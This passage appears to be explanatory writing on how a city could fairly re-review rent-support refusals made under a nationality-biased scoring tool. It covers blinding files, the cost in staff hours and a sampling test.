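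New staff avoid these problems only if the city first removes the score, the original decision, and any notes written after the score appeared from the files. The score can also affect what evidence is in a file. If a high score led someone to request extra bank statements, the file now contains more possible reasons for refusal. The city can't always delete such evidence, but it can mark it and ask whether staff would have requested it from any applicant. It should also hide names and birthplaces where the decision doesn't depend on them, since a reviewer could guess nationality from them even without the tool. Ideally, the new staff should never have used the tool on other files, in case it has influenced how they judge applicants.

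If new staff need 45 minutes per file and the original staff need 20, using new staff adds about 417 hours over 1,000 files. That extra work prevents 100 wrongful refusals at 50% remaining influence, or about one for every four hours, and 50 at 25%, or about one for every eight hours. The city may well think the extra hours are worthwhile in either case, since each wrongful refusal means a family loses its rent support because of its nationality.

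If the city doubts that the difference is so large, it can test both methods on a random selection of files. With 100 files for each method, a gap of 10 percentage points in refusal rates could easily be due to chance, but with 300 for each it would be fairly strong evidence. The new staff might just be more lenient, so both groups should also decide some fresh applications that never had a score. If the original staff refuse more often only on the old files, the city should also send the files they redecided in the test to the new staff.
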